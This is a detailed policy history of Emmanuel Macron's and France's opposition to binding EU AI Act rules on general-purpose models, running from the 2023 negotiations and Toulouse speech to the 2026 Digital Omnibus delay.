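# Emmanuel Macron's opposition to strict European AI regulation

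## The AI Act agreement and France's objections before it

On 8 December 2023, European Union negotiators agreed on the AI Act, a law that governs artificial intelligence in the EU's 27 member states. Three days later, French president Emmanuel Macron said in a speech in Toulouse that Europe risked regulating things it would no longer produce or invent. The law's negotiators replied that clear rules would help European companies. The argument continued for years after the negotiations ended.

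Macron objected mainly to the Act's duties on companies that develop general-purpose AI models, such as the model behind ChatGPT. Those duties were a late addition to a law originally designed around the uses of AI.

### Uses first, models later

The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed the Act in April 2021. Its principle was that the rules should grow stricter as the possible harm grows. The European Commission's *Commission welcomes political agreement on Artificial Intelligence Act* describes how the agreed text sorts AI systems by what people use them for:

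- **Banned uses.** Examples are governments or companies scoring people on their social behaviour, employers using AI to read their workers' emotions, and toys with voice assistants that encourage children to do dangerous things.
- **High-risk systems.** These are systems whose errors can harm safety or rights, such as medical devices, software for recruiting staff, and controls for water, gas and electricity supply. Their developers must manage risks, use good data, log the system's activity, document it and provide for human oversight.
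- **Systems with transparency duties.** Users of a chatbot should know that they are dealing with a machine, and deepfakes must carry a label.
- **Everything else.** Spam filters and recommender systems carry no duties. The Commission puts the vast majority of AI systems here.

A general-purpose AI model, which most people in the 2023 debate called a "foundation model", fits this scheme badly because it has no single use. A developer trains the model once, on a very large amount of data. The same company or another one then builds it into a system with a specific use, such as a chatbot, a hiring tool or a medical assistant. A law that regulates only uses places duties on whoever builds the final system, but none on the developer of the model.

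Governments were already considering how to regulate general-purpose AI before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, and France helped shape the first proposed rules. Kohn and van Neerven (2023), in *Will Disagreement Over Foundation Models Put the EU AI Act at Risk?*, trace the drafts through the Council, where the member states' governments vote and the presidency passes to a new country every six months. Slovenia's 2021 draft left general-purpose AI outside the law unless someone sold or used it for a purpose that the law covered. France, which took over the presidency in 2022, proposed applying some duties to general-purpose AI that might serve as a high-risk system or as a component of one. The Czech presidency then proposed applying all the high-risk duties in such cases.

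After ChatGPT gained a mass audience, Parliament reacted in June 2023 by adding Article 28b, which put duties on the developers of foundation models whatever the risk class of the final product. This went further than the French draft of 2022, which had tied its duties to a possible high-risk use. France's later opposition therefore went against the spirit of that draft, though its negotiators could say that they had never agreed to regulate models as such.

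### Who decides, and where France stood

An EU law like the AI Act needs the consent of both Parliament and the Council. Each adopts its own version, then small teams from the two negotiate a common text behind closed doors, with the Commission present, in meetings called trilogues. Brando Benifei, an Italian social democrat, and Dragos Tudorache, a Romanian liberal, led for Parliament. Spain, which held the Council presidency in the second half of 2023, negotiated for the governments. Thierry Breton, the French commissioner for the internal market, represented the Commission.

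France did not negotiate the final text directly, but its vote in the Council gave it influence, since Spain, negotiating for the Council, could only agree to a text that enough governments would accept. The Council passes such laws by a qualified majority of 15 of the 27 states, with at least 65% of the EU's population. Four states with more than 35% of the population can block a law. France, Germany and Italy together have close to half, so with one more ally they could have stopped the Act. When the three publicly opposed binding rules for models, Table.Media's *AI Act* (2023) reported that a qualified majority for such rules was no longer expected.

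### Macron's position from June to November 2023

Macron set out his view on 14 June 2023 at VivaTech, a technology fair in Paris, on the day that the European Parliament adopted its version of the AI Act. He was answering a question from Arthur Mensch, chief executive of Mistral AI, a French developer of general-purpose models then four weeks old. Mensch accepted that regulation was necessary but saw in Parliament's discussions "a strong risk that regulation will hamper innovation", according to the transcript in French Tech Journal's *In The Spotlight* (2023).

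Macron's 16-minute reply put investment first. *France President Emmanuel Macron isn't worried about A.I. destroying humanity* (Vanham and Gordon, 2023) quotes him as saying, "We're going to invest like crazy." The largest named item was €500 million for five to ten research and training centres, which the French government's *France 2030 : Emmanuel Macron annonce un effort sans précédent* (2023) set out two days later. That was less than five times what Mistral AI alone had just raised from private investors. On the Act itself, the law firm Kramer Levin quotes him describing a worst case in which Europe invested much less than the United States and China, failed to produce leading companies, and yet chose "to start with regulation". This complaint about the order in which Europe was doing things was an early outline of his Toulouse argument.

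Macron also complained about the pace of regulation. "We're regulating too slowly," he said in an Associated Press report carried by Newsday (2023), and he warned that the rules would rest on knowledge "almost already obsolete" by the time they came out. He wanted "smart" rules, was wary of "too rigid" ones, and called for wider talks that included Britain and the United States. A law can be both slow and rigid if it takes years to write and then fixes one moment's picture of the technology. The Act's history partly supports his complaint, since the 2021 proposal had nothing on the models that dominated the field two years later. Legislators did rewrite the text when the technology changed, but France came to oppose that rewriting.

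Breton answered within the week. In *Artificial intelligence* (Breton, 2023), he argued that a clear legal framework gives start-ups the certainty they need to innovate, and he pointed out that all 27 governments, including France's, had agreed a common position in December 2022.

By the autumn a deal on models seemed close. After the trilogue of 24 October, Kohn and van Neerven write, Parliament was ready to replace its uniform rules with tiers, with the strictest duties for the most powerful models, most of them from outside Europe. On 5 November Spain circulated a draft that would require every developer of a foundation model to document it and show compliance with copyright law. Developers of the most powerful models would also have to register them, assess their systemic risks and accept audits. Four days later, in a technical working group of the Council, France, Germany and Italy opposed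 any rules for foundation models, and Parliament's representatives reportedly ended the meeting two hours early. Kai Zenner, an adviser to the German member of Parliament Axel Voss, told the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, that as he left the room he would have given the law a chance of "maybe 0% or 10%". The IAPP names France and Germany as the leaders of the opposition, but according to Euractiv's *France, Germany, Italy push for 'mandatory self-regulation' for foundation models* (2023), France started it and the other two joined.

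On 17 November Macron returned to the theme in a video message to the launch of Kyutai, a nonprofit AI laboratory in Paris with almost €300 million in funding. He said regulation must be "controlled, not punitive" and the Act should "regulate the uses, rather than the technologies themselves", as Agence France-Presse reported in Firstpost's *France Prez Emmanuel Macron warns against over regulating artificial intelligence* (2023). Taken literally, the second statement would have removed AI models from the Act.

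### The non-paper and its mechanism

The next day, France, Germany and Italy set out the same idea in a two-page non-paper, an informal document in which governments state a negotiating position. *An innovation-friendly approach based on European values for the AI Act* (2023) welcomes the Act's rules on how AI is used. For foundation models, it rejects "un-tested norms" and proposes "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct".

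Every developer would have to publish a model card for each model, explaining how it worked, what it could do and where its limits lay. The three governments drew their examples of what a card could contain from industry practice: the number of parameters, the intended use, the results of studies on bias, and the findings of red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses. A governance body could check the cards and help write guidelines. Companies would have an easy way to report a developer that broke the code, and the authority would publish suspected violations.

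No sanctions would apply during an initial observation period, whose length was still to be fixed. If developers repeatedly broke the transparency rules in that time and failed to correct breaches that others reported, a sanction system "could" follow, after an analysis and an impact assessment. On this wording, sanctions would cover only failures of transparency, so a developer who honestly recorded a dangerous flaw in the model card would have faced little risk of sanctions under the code.

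Meyer (2023), in *Europe's quest to lead in AI regulation is in serious doubt*, uses OpenAI to show what would have changed in practice. The Act would have covered the ChatGPT application but not GPT-4, the model that powered it.

The non-paper also opposed a "two-tier approach", although tiers would have spared small European developers the heaviest duties. According to the technology news site The Decoder, the three governments feared that if the code bound only the large, mainly American companies, customers would trust the smaller European ones less. The governments thus expected visible rules to attract customers, which was also a main argument of their critics.

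### The reply in *Le Monde*

Reuters, in Euronews' *EU AI Act* (2023), reported that the three-country agreement should speed up the negotiations. In Parliament, however, an official speaking anonymously to Euractiv called it "a declaration of war". Voss rejected it outright. Meyer quotes him as arguing that even minimum standards for self-regulation would have to cover transparency, cybersecurity and information duties, which were exactly what Parliament was asking for. Tudorache had already told Le Monde (2023) in October that voluntary commitments were not enough, as social networks had shown.

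Fourteen AI specialists, including the Canadian deep-learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio, published the fullest reply in *Le Monde* on 27 November. *Renoncer à un encadrement juridique ambitieux de l'intelligence artificielle* (Bengio, Chatila and Miailhe, 2023) defended Parliament's June text, which required developers to reduce risks, document their models for the companies that build on them, and let independent experts test the models before release and regularly afterwards.

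Much of their case concerned industry. Foundation models are unreliable, they wrote, and even their designers do not understand precisely how they work. If the law placed nearly all duties on the companies that build products with these models, European makers of cars, aircraft and medical equipment would answer for faults they did not cause and could not inspect, while the models' suppliers would escape responsibility. The fourteen argued that these industries had the most to lose because they had built their success on the safety of critical functions. They also feared that smaller firms would become dependent on the most powerful model suppliers. They expected compliance to benefit Europe's own young model developers by serving as a label of trust at home and abroad.

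They also cited public safety, arguing that models could feed a wave of disinformation, fraud and cybersecurity accidents, and that there was no guarantee companies would follow a voluntary code. They added that Europe would be retreating just as President Biden had signed an executive order on AI and Britain and China were starting to act.

The article's strongest argument is about who bears the fault, because the non-paper contains only a partial answer to it. A car maker can learn a model's known limits from its model card, but the card does not oblige the supplier to fix anything. The competitive claims on both sides were weaker. The non-paper gave no estimate of what binding rules would cost Mistral AI or its German counterpart Aleph Alpha, and the fourteen had no evidence that buyers would pay for a label of trust.

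### The compromise of 8 December

The Commission had meanwhile drafted a compromise. According to Kohn and van Neerven, its text of 19 November kept the tiers and took model cards from the non-paper. It replaced "foundation model" with "general-purpose AI model", used computing power as the first measure of systemic risk, and did not mention sanctions.

The last trilogue began at three in the afternoon on Wednesday 6 December and ended shortly before midnight on Friday, after more than 37 hours of talks. The negotiators settled the question of models in the first 22 hours, according to the Brussels news service Agence Europe. Developers of all general-purpose AI models would have to draw up technical documentation, comply with EU copyright law and publish detailed summaries of their training content. For systemic-risk models, the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act* lists further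 duties:

- to evaluate the model and test it against deliberate attack;
- to assess and reduce systemic risks;
- to report serious incidents to the Commission;
- to secure the model against cyberattack and report on its energy efficiency.

The line between the two groups was a total of 10^25 computing operations in training. Ten thousand chips, each performing 10^15 operations a second without pause, would reach that total in about twelve days. Open-source models were exempt unless they posed a systemic risk or their developer marketed a high-risk system.

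Fines could reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover for banned uses, €15 million or 3% for breaching other duties, and €7.5 million or 1.5% for supplying incorrect information, whichever was higher in each case. The Council of the EU's *Artificial intelligence act* (2023) mentions lower caps for small companies and start-ups. A new AI Office inside the Commission would enforce the rules on models.

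France lost on the main point, because the duties on models were binding and backed by fines. In *The European AI Act is here!* (2023), Commissioner Breton announced a "two-tier approach", which the non-paper had opposed. Agence Europe concluded that Parliament's approach "seems to have prevailed".

The French government could still point to gains. The agreement kept codes, but as a way to comply with the law and no longer as a substitute for it. The documentation duty for ordinary models resembled the model card. Mistral AI, whose first model anyone could download for free, stood to benefit from the open-source exemption and from a threshold set well above its early models. It is doubtful how much of this France owed to its November campaign, because Spain's draft of 5 November had already reserved the heavy duties for the most powerful models. The clearest softening since then is that Parliament's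 list of agreed duties omits the audits and registration in that draft.

The governments as a group got more of what they wanted on policing and defence, where the Council obtained exceptions to the ban on live facial recognition and an exemption for military systems.

The deal was still provisional when Macron spoke in Toulouse on 11 December. Ambassadors from the 27 governments were due to examine it four days later, and according to the Council of the EU's timeline, the Council held its final vote on 21 May 2024.

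## What Macron said in Toulouse and how the negotiators replied

Macron's speech of 11 December 2023 was mainly about public investment. According to UNN's *France plans to accelerate research on natural hydrogen*, he gave it at an Airbus site in Toulouse to mark two years of France 2030, a state plan to build up new industries. The plan had a budget of €54 billion, almost half of it already committed, according to *France 2030* (2023), a news summary of the day's announcements. Macron named natural hydrogen, space cargo and electronic components for AI as new areas for support. As he had at VivaTech in June, he both promised money and complained about the AI Act.

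### What he called "not a good idea"

Macron spoke in French, and English versions of his best-known sentence differ. *Emmanuel Macron warns that the new act on artificial intelligence may hinder* (2023), a Slovenian report from Računalniške novice, quotes him as saying that Europe can decide to "regulate much faster and much more strongly than our main competitors", but will then regulate "things that we will no longer produce or invent". The Chinese Financial News Agency puts the last part in the present tense ("we're no longer producing or inventing"), as does Brussels Signal's *EU’s AI regulation framework ‘not a good idea’, Macron says*.

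The future tense fits the rest of the speech better. It makes Macron's remark a prediction that Europe will stop making AI models if it regulates too hard, whereas the present tense would make it a claim that Europe had already stopped. His example of "French genius" was Mistral AI, which investors had just valued at €2 billion. On the day of the speech, Mistral released a model that outside researchers compared favourably with ChatGPT. Macron also warned about losing "leaders or pioneers", which makes sense only if Europe still had some.

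Macron was objecting to rules so much earlier and heavier than other countries' that European companies drop out and only foreign products remain to regulate. Brussels Signal reported him as calling the whole plan to regulate AI in the EU "not a good idea", but in the longer versions of the passage the words are "never a good idea" and come straight after the sentence about outpacing competitors. He feared in particular that the EU would have the world's toughest regime for foundation models. The November non-paper had accepted the Act's rules on uses, and Macron did not withdraw that acceptance in the reported passages from Toulouse.

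### The argument step by step

Press reports give only fragments of the speech. In its strongest form, the argument runs as follows:

1. Europe is far behind the United States and China in AI.
2. Britain, France's closest rival in Europe, will not have the same rules. Macron called France probably the leading AI country in continental Europe and roughly level with the British, who "will not have" such rules for foundation models.
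3. Duties on models weigh more heavily on new companies than on established ones.
4. If Europe's few model developers fail, move away or never start, Europeans will use foreign models, and the Act will govern other people's products.
5. The EU should therefore go back to the law if it costs Europe its leaders or pioneers.

Macron's argument assumes that the rules would burden new companies more than established ones, though the reported passages do not say so. If the duties weighed equally on everyone who sells models in Europe, Mistral would be no worse off against OpenAI than before. The usual reason for expecting an unequal burden is that much of the cost of compliance is fixed. If documenting a model took five people working full-time, that would be a sixth of the staff at a start-up with 30 employees, but less than 0.2% at a company with 3,000. Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl, who led the technology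 industry association DigitalEurope, made a similar complaint that week. Računalniške novice quotes her as saying that companies would spend their resources on lawyers instead of data engineers.

This burden is more serious because Europe is behind in AI and Britain's rules are lighter. A few months of paperwork may do more harm to a company trying to catch up than to one with a long lead, and a founder who dislikes the EU's rules can set up in London.

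Macron said that Europe would have to revisit the rules if it lost pioneers because of them. This was a more modest position than much of the coverage suggested, since he was calling for a later review and France remained free to approve the Act. The European Conservative's *EU’s AI Act Slammed As Innovation Killer* reported "strong speculation" that Paris would try to derail the law. The speculation had some basis, because France, Germany and Italy were holding early discussions about changing or blocking the text, though people familiar with the talks expected it to pass. Agence Europe's *AI Act, Member States give green light to political agreement* reports that the member states' ambassadors approved it on 2 February 2024 with few last-minute changes.

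Macron's condition is hard to apply. Start-ups fail or move for many reasons, including a lack of capital, customers or computing power. He gave no way to tell which losses the Act had caused, so supporters and opponents of the law could disagree about whether the same company's failure justified reopening the law.

### Breton, Macron and the example of Mistral

French media saw the speech partly as an attack on Thierry Breton, according to Brussels Signal. The two men had clashed on several issues, and in August 2023 a senior French government source had told Politico that Macron would never support Breton for Commission president. The European Conservative, however, described Breton as Macron's ally. Rivalry may have made the speech blunter, but it cannot explain the objection itself, which Macron had been raising since June and which the German and Italian governments shared by November.

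Their disagreement about Mistral matters more to the argument. At an event in Marseille in late November, Breton said that Mistral was lobbying, as companies do, to protect its business and not the public interest. HyScaler's *Empower Ambitions* (2023), which summarises press coverage of the event, adds that he praised the nonprofit laboratory Kyutai as a venture for the common good. Mistral's lobbying was politically awkward for Macron because Cédric O, a co-founder who led it, had been his digital minister until 2022. Fortune (2023) reported on 27 November that Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risks, had publicly objected to former ministers lobbying on their old portfolios.

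So when Macron held up Mistral as his example two weeks later, critics could already reply that he was confusing one company's interest with Europe's. A public affairs manager at another French technology company answered that although Mistral served private interests, anyone could use what it released, as with Kyutai. Breton's remark is a good reason to check Mistral's claims but not to assume they are false, because a company's motive for complaining about a cost is weak evidence of how large the cost is.

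### Vestager's reply

Breton, Benifei, Tudorache and the Spanish presidency do not appear to have answered the Toulouse speech directly. The closest to an official reply came from Margrethe Vestager, the Commission's executive vice-president for competition and digital policy, in a Financial Times interview. Slashdot's *EU Competition Chief Defends AI Act After Macron's Attack* (2023) carried an extract on 29 December. The newspaper presented her remarks as a defence of the law after Macron's criticism, but the words it quoted do not mention him.

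Vestager said that the Act would "not harm innovation and research, but actually enhance it". Her reason, like Breton's in June, was legal certainty. Companies that develop foundation models or want to use them would know in advance what regulators would look for once a product was in use. She was responding to the idea that duties on models hold new companies back. A start-up with little money may prefer a known cost to the risk of building a product that a regulator later forbids, and a hospital or bank may buy more readily from a supplier whose obligations it understands.

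ANSA (2024) reports that she acknowledged the disadvantages European technology firms face against their American rivals, including less access to venture capital. She said that regulation "in itself is not the only response" and that it would create confidence in the market, but Europe also needed investment and people who used the technology. If a shortage of capital is the main reason Europe is behind, loosening the Act would not fix the problem. Macron could agree and still argue that companies short of capital should be the last to have to pay for compliance.

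Her case has two gaps. Certainty requires precise rules, but in December 2023 the codes that were to spell out the duties for models did not yet exist. In the published extracts, she also did not say why a developer should prefer clear duties in the EU to no such duties in Britain.

### What the negotiators had argued elsewhere

The rest of the defenders' case comes from statements that they made before the speech, or months afterwards to other audiences.

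Macron treated Europe's speed in regulating AI as a handicap, whereas Breton had called it an advantage on 8 December, the night of the deal. Breton said companies "backed by non-EU countries" had tried to discourage the EU because they knew that whoever writes the first rules can set the global standard. If other countries copy the Act, European companies will already comply when their competitors have to start. Norman Lewis, a visiting research fellow at the think tank MCC Brussels, disagreed. In the week of Macron's speech, he told The European Conservative that the EU's market no longer had the weight to spread its rules abroad, as it had with the GDPR, its data protection law. "Referees don't win matches," he added. Breton's argument depends on whether other governments copy the Act, which neither he nor Lewis could know in 2023.

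The Act applies to any company that puts a model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. A British developer that wants French or German customers must therefore follow the same rules as Mistral. This is probably the best answer to Macron's point about Britain, but it is only a partial one, because a British start-up can find its first customers at home and take on the EU's rules later, while Mistral's home market is subject to them from the start.

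The negotiators had also tried to keep the Act consistent with other countries' approaches. Tudorache told Le Monde in October that he saw no "contradiction" between the Act and Britain's initiative on extreme AI risks. The Council of the EU (2023) announced on 9 December that the deal followed the approach to defining an AI system used by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries that includes Britain and the United States. A shared definition saves companies some legal work but doesn't reduce the difference in duties that Macron had complained about.

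In December 2023, GPT-4 was the only model thought to exceed the computing threshold for the AI Act's most expensive duties, so Mistral faced the lighter tier. That weakens the claim that the Act's model rules hit newcomers hardest, at least for those duties. It is less reassuring for a company that hopes to catch up with OpenAI, because it would cross the threshold if it succeeded.

Breton also argued that the rules would help smaller companies, because model developers would have to share important information with the companies that build on their models, "including many SMEs" (small and medium-sized enterprises). Far more European start-ups use models than train them. Bengio and his co-authors had made the same point in November about car and aircraft makers. Macron counted only model developers among Europe's pioneers, so his argument leaves out this benefit.

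In a letter to the French National Assembly dated 3 April 2024, the European Commission pointed to other help for smaller firms and start-ups: regulatory sandboxes, which let companies try out AI systems under a regulator's supervision, and measures that would lighten the burden on these firms. Sandboxes mostly help companies with a particular AI system to test, such as a tool for reading medical scans, and are less useful to a company whose product is the model.

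The Act's opponents included allies of established companies as well as the newcomers whom Macron wanted to protect. On the day of the speech, Fortune (2023) printed a comment from Daniel Castro of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank whose funders include Microsoft, Google and Amazon. He said that lawmakers should have paused until they understood what they were regulating. If the rules had mainly protected established companies from new competitors, those companies' allies would have had less reason to oppose them.

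**Losing pioneers.** Breton had dismissed the fear of an exodus on 27 June 2023, when he told Euronews that "no one will leave" because companies could not afford to give up the world's biggest digital market (Mc Mahon and Liboreiro, 2023, *'No one will leave' the EU market because of new AI rules*). That may well be right about companies that sell in Europe, but Macron was concerned about where companies develop their models. A founder can move a laboratory from Paris to London or San Francisco and still sell to customers in France, so Europe could lose its AI industry even if every company kept selling there.

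Breton gave a better answer to the foreign affairs committee of the French National Assembly on 30 April 2024. According to the minutes, the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 53* (2024), he attributed Europe's weakness in technology to its divided market. When he took office in 2019, he said, there were 27 national digital markets with 27 regulators. Facebook's technology was nothing extraordinary, but it had succeeded because it could address a single market of 330 million consumers. One set of European rules would give European companies the same chance. On this view, without the Act, European countries might have passed separate AI laws, which a small company would find harder to follow than a single European one.

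At the same hearing, Breton said that the Commission had proposed a law based only on risk and that Parliament had added the model rules. His account omitted the governments' own earlier drafts, including the French one of 2022. It also distanced him somewhat from the part of the law that Macron disliked most. Less than five months earlier, Breton had celebrated the "binding but balanced" framework for large models as a European first.

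According to DataEthics, Macron preferred a voluntary regime for foundation models, as in the United States and Britain, where Mistral had its main competitors. Tudorache had dismissed voluntary commitments in October, and on 23 November Benifei had told ANSA (2023), "We are not prepared to accept light self-regulation for the most powerful models." On 8 December, Breton said that enforcement and "tough penalties" set the Act apart from the many voluntary frameworks elsewhere.

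Macron's own description of the race somewhat supports their objection. If European developers are far behind and under pressure to catch up, they have a strong reason to skip slow and expensive safety tests, and so do the American companies trying to stay ahead. A voluntary code relies on companies to run those tests when competition makes it hardest for them to do so.

Governments routinely regulate imported toys, medicines and cars because the harm occurs where people use the product. Macron's most quotable line rests on the assumption that there is little point in regulating what Europe does not make. In a European Commission (2023) statement of 18 June, Breton had likened the certification of medical AI to the approval of a car model before it goes on the road. Benifei's case also rested on protection. When he welcomed the deal on 9 December, he said that it would put "rights and freedoms"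 at the heart of AI's development, as Agence Europe reported, and he did not mention European market share.

The reported passages of Macron's speech do not address those harms. A European who loses a job offer because of a faulty hiring tool needs protection whether the model behind it comes from Paris or California. But a government that depends on foreign suppliers may find it harder to enforce its rules, since it has no domestic alternative if a supplier withdraws. Here Macron's worry about production and Benifei's concern for rights overlap more than either man's statements suggest.

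## France's push to simplify and delay the Act, 2024 to 2026

### From Toulouse to the vote of 2 February 2024

France tried to change the deal between Macron's speech in Toulouse and the member states' first vote on the agreed text, less than eight weeks later. At a debriefing for the governments on 15 December 2023, France, Germany, Italy and Poland raised demands, according to Axios' *EU isn't done with its AI Act yet* (2023). The law firm Pinsent Masons reported that a French official told Politico France wanted to reopen the trilogue talks.

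Open Future's *Compromise text approved by the Member States* (2024) describes two points about general-purpose AI models that still divided France from the other member states at the end of the negotiations. France thought the duty to publish a summary of training content was too broad. A detailed summary helps authors and publishers find out whether a developer used their work, but it may also show competitors how the developer built the model. France also thought the computing threshold for systemic-risk models was too low. A higher threshold would have let Mistral train models with more computing power before the heavier duties applied.

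Bertuzzi (2024), reporting for Euractiv on the day of the vote, writes that France tried to delay the vote and to gather a blocking minority that could win concessions or even defeat the deal. Belgium, which had taken over the Council presidency in January, offered the governments a final text on a take-it-or-leave-it basis because it feared that any significant change would endanger the agreement with Parliament.

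With about 15% of the EU's population, France could not block the Act without large allies, and it lost them in the last week. Germany's digital minister, Volker Wissing, was isolated in his coalition and announced on 30 January that Germany would support the text. Agence Europe wrote that the threat of a block had "lessened considerably". Italy had no leading AI start-up to defend and wanted to avoid a quarrel while it chaired the G7, where AI was a major topic. Bertuzzi reports that the French government was also divided. The economy ministry opposed the deal, but the culture ministry wanted to protect copyright holders and the interior ministry was satisfied with the exceptions for the police.

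Unable to stop the law, France tried to influence how the Commission would apply it. Electron Libre's *IA Act France loses and is seeking an interpretative statement* called this a "desperate" attempt, but the Commission did make a declaration when the ambassadors met on 2 February, and all 27 governments then approved the text. France listed the points that mattered to it in a statement printed in the Council of the EU's *Draft Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024):

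- expert groups and consultations, so that the Act would not duplicate the rules that already governed particular industries;
- a template for the summary of training data that would balance trade secrets against the rights of copyright holders;
- flexible implementation, with updates as technology advanced, in particular to the criteria for classifying general-purpose models.

The French economy and finance ministry told Agence Europe that France had dropped its opposition "because we have been heard". Open Future wrote that France had "backed down", which was closer to the truth about the text itself, since the threshold and the duty to publish a summary both survived. France obtained a mention of business secrecy, but in a recital, which explains a law's purpose and creates no duty of its own. The declaration was still useful to France, which could later remind the Commission of a promise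 to keep the threshold up to date.

When the Council formally adopted the Act in May 2024, France issued a statement welcoming "this innovative text" and asking the EU to amend it "as necessary". The statement was milder than Macron's warning in Toulouse that the rules might have to be reopened. His minister for digital affairs said the Act would help the EU regulate AI "while preserving innovation", according to Brussels Signal's *European Council unanimously approves Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024).

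### Macron's promises to simplify

Between the two votes, on 25 April 2024, Macron gave a speech on Europe's future at the Sorbonne in Paris. In the official English text, *French President delivers speech on Europe at the Sorbonne* (2024), he blamed Europe's economic weakness on "over-regulating, under-investing", being too open to trade and failing to defend its interests. He wanted the EU to spend its next five-year term on "several waves of simplification", starting with the duties on small and medium-sized companies, but "without removing any of our ambitions". On AI, he said Europe had 3% of the world's computing capacity and needed at least 20% by 2030 to 2035.

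Macron supported regulating technology companies in other ways. In the same speech he called for parental control of children's online access up to age 15, and for closing some sites if platforms did not employ moderators.

He also applied the worry behind his Toulouse remark to trade. He argued that if Europe put heavy constraints on its own producers and none on imports, it would be left with consumers but no producers who met its standards. He wanted imported goods to meet the same rules, as the AI Act already requires of foreign AI models. This would not lower compliance costs for small European companies.

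Macron repeated his complaint about over-regulation and under-investment at a conference in Berlin in October 2024. French policy on the AI Act was more cautious than his speeches. *EU threshold for AI models with 'systemic risk' needs reviewing, France urges* (Bertuzzi and Comte, 2025) describes a paper of 20 January 2025 in which the government asked the Commission for a "legislative pause". The Commission would leave the law unchanged and concentrate on guidelines, including on how the Act fits with the rules for particular industries. It would also finish the code of practice for developers of general-purpose models.

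France asked the Commission to revise the systemic-risk threshold before the duties on models took effect on 2 August 2025, as the declaration of February 2024 allowed. But it wanted more regulation in one respect, and proposed extending the Digital Markets Act, the EU law that restrains dominant technology companies, to the whole AI supply chain. This would have mostly constrained Mistral's largest competitors.

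On 10 February 2025, Macron closed the first day of the AI Action Summit in Paris with the promise "we will simplify". Silicon UK's *France, EU Promise Simplified Regulation For AI Growth* quotes him saying Europe must "resynchronise with the rest of the world" and reports that France and the EU would reduce their oversight of AI. The official transcript, *Déclaration de M. Emmanuel Macron, président de la République, sur l'intelligence artificielle* (2025), uses the word "synchronize" instead, and the same sentence goes on to mention authorisations and clinical trials "in all the different sectors".

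In that speech, Macron complained that Europe was "most of the time too slow". He took the rebuilding of Notre-Dame cathedral as his model, with its fixed deadline, streamlined procedures and one person in charge, and promised the same approach for data centres and for permission to bring AI products to market. He was mainly promising faster permits. He did not name the AI Act, and it's hard to read the speech as a plan to amend it. He also said that France would go on defending copyright.

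### The request for delay in Berlin

France and Germany held a Summit on European Digital Sovereignty in Berlin on 18 November 2025. France's digital minister, Anne Le Hénanff, told the summit that both governments supported a one-year delay of the Act's rules for high-risk systems, as MLex's *12-month delay for EU AI Act’s high-risk regime* reported. Macron said there that Europe's wish to build its own technology was "a refusal of being a vassal", according to AFP's *Merz, Macron vow to fight for European digital 'sovereignty'* (2025). AFP also reported that a German statement after the summit asked for a 12-month postponement of parts of the law.

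Macron and the German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, welcomed a delay to 2027, according to heise online's *Sovereignty Summit*. The Council of the EU's *Summit on European Digital Sovereignty* (2025), the two governments' own account for their EU partners, mentions commitments to simplify rules but not the delay.

The duties on high-risk systems were due to start in August 2026, so a 12-month delay would have moved them to August 2027. The request did not cover the duties on general-purpose AI models, which had already applied for three months.

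This was nearly the reverse of France's position in 2023, when Macron wanted the EU to regulate uses of AI rather than the technology itself. France was now asking for more time on the rules for uses, while the rules for models stayed in place. Timing probably explains much of the change, since the high-risk duties were nine months away and companies did not yet have the technical standards they needed to comply.

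In 2025, France's main argument for delay was the Act's lack of certainty. Le Hénanff said that "the AI Act now comes with too many uncertainties," and that these were slowing innovation while the United States and China led the race (Armangau and Genovese, 2025, *France and Germany support simplification push for digital rules*). Breton and Vestager had defended the Act in 2023 by promising companies legal certainty.

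### The Digital Omnibus on AI

The Commission presented its proposal the next day, 19 November 2025. The proposal was an omnibus, a law that amends several existing rules at once, and belonged to a wider package that also covered data protection. A draft described by Armangau and Genovese would have moved the main high-risk duties from August 2026 to December 2027, four months later than France and Germany had publicly requested. It would also have lightened reporting duties for smaller companies and delayed the labelling of AI-generated content until 2027. The Commission attributed the high-risk delay to the difficulty of preparing standards.

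Members of the European Parliament from several political groups, including Renew, to which Macron's party belongs, told Euronews that they would vote against the plan. Three campaign groups wrote to Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, that the changes to data protection and AI law went "far beyond mere simplification".

In January 2026 France tried to go further than the Commission. *France seeks to split AI Act delay from changes* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reports that France looked for allies to separate the delay from the other amendments. The delay was urgent because the high-risk duties would have started on time without a new law by 2 August. If the EU passed the delay alone, governments could take longer over the rest and change the Act more deeply. Other governments doubted this was the best approach, and the final law kept the delay and the amendments together.

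Negotiators for Parliament and the Council reached a political agreement in early May 2026. Parliament approved it on 16 June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament. The Council gave final approval on 29 June, about a month before the original deadline.

| Rule | Original date | Current date |
|---|---|---|
| First eight banned practices | February 2025 | Unchanged |
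| Duties on general-purpose AI models | August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Commission's power to enforce those duties | August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Ban on "nudifier" apps | None | December 2026 |
| Technical marking of AI-generated content, end of grace period | August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| National regulatory sandboxes | August 2026 | 2 August 2027 |
| High-risk uses, such as hiring and credit | August 2026 | December 2027 |
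| High-risk AI in regulated products, such as lifts and medical devices | August 2027 | August 2028 |

Under the law, the AI Act no longer applies directly to products covered by the EU's Machinery Regulation, such as factory robots and forklift trucks, according to EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). The Commission will instead add health and safety requirements for high-risk AI to that regulation's rules. The Act still applies to lifts, toys, medical devices and watercraft, but the Commission can switch off parts of it where the rules for those products contain similar requirements for AI. The Commission must also publish guidance on how companies can comply at the lowest cost.

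The omnibus made other parts of the Act stricter. It bans AI systems, known as nudifier apps, that turn ordinary photographs of real people into nude images without their consent, as well as systems that produce child sexual abuse material. It also gives companies less time to start marking AI-generated content than the Commission's draft had offered.

The Act's duties on AI models, which Macron attacked in Toulouse, took effect on their original schedule. They have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them with fines since 2 August 2026.

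### How much France obtained

France asked for a delay of the high-risk rules and got a longer one than it had requested, but it was not mainly responsible for the delay. CADE's *France joins Germany in calling for a one-year pause* notes that Germany had called for the delay earlier, and that Sweden and Czechia had argued for one for months. The Commission had also written a delay into its draft before Le Hénanff spoke in Berlin. French support made it easier to find a majority in the Council, but the missing standards would have been a strong reason for delay even without that support.

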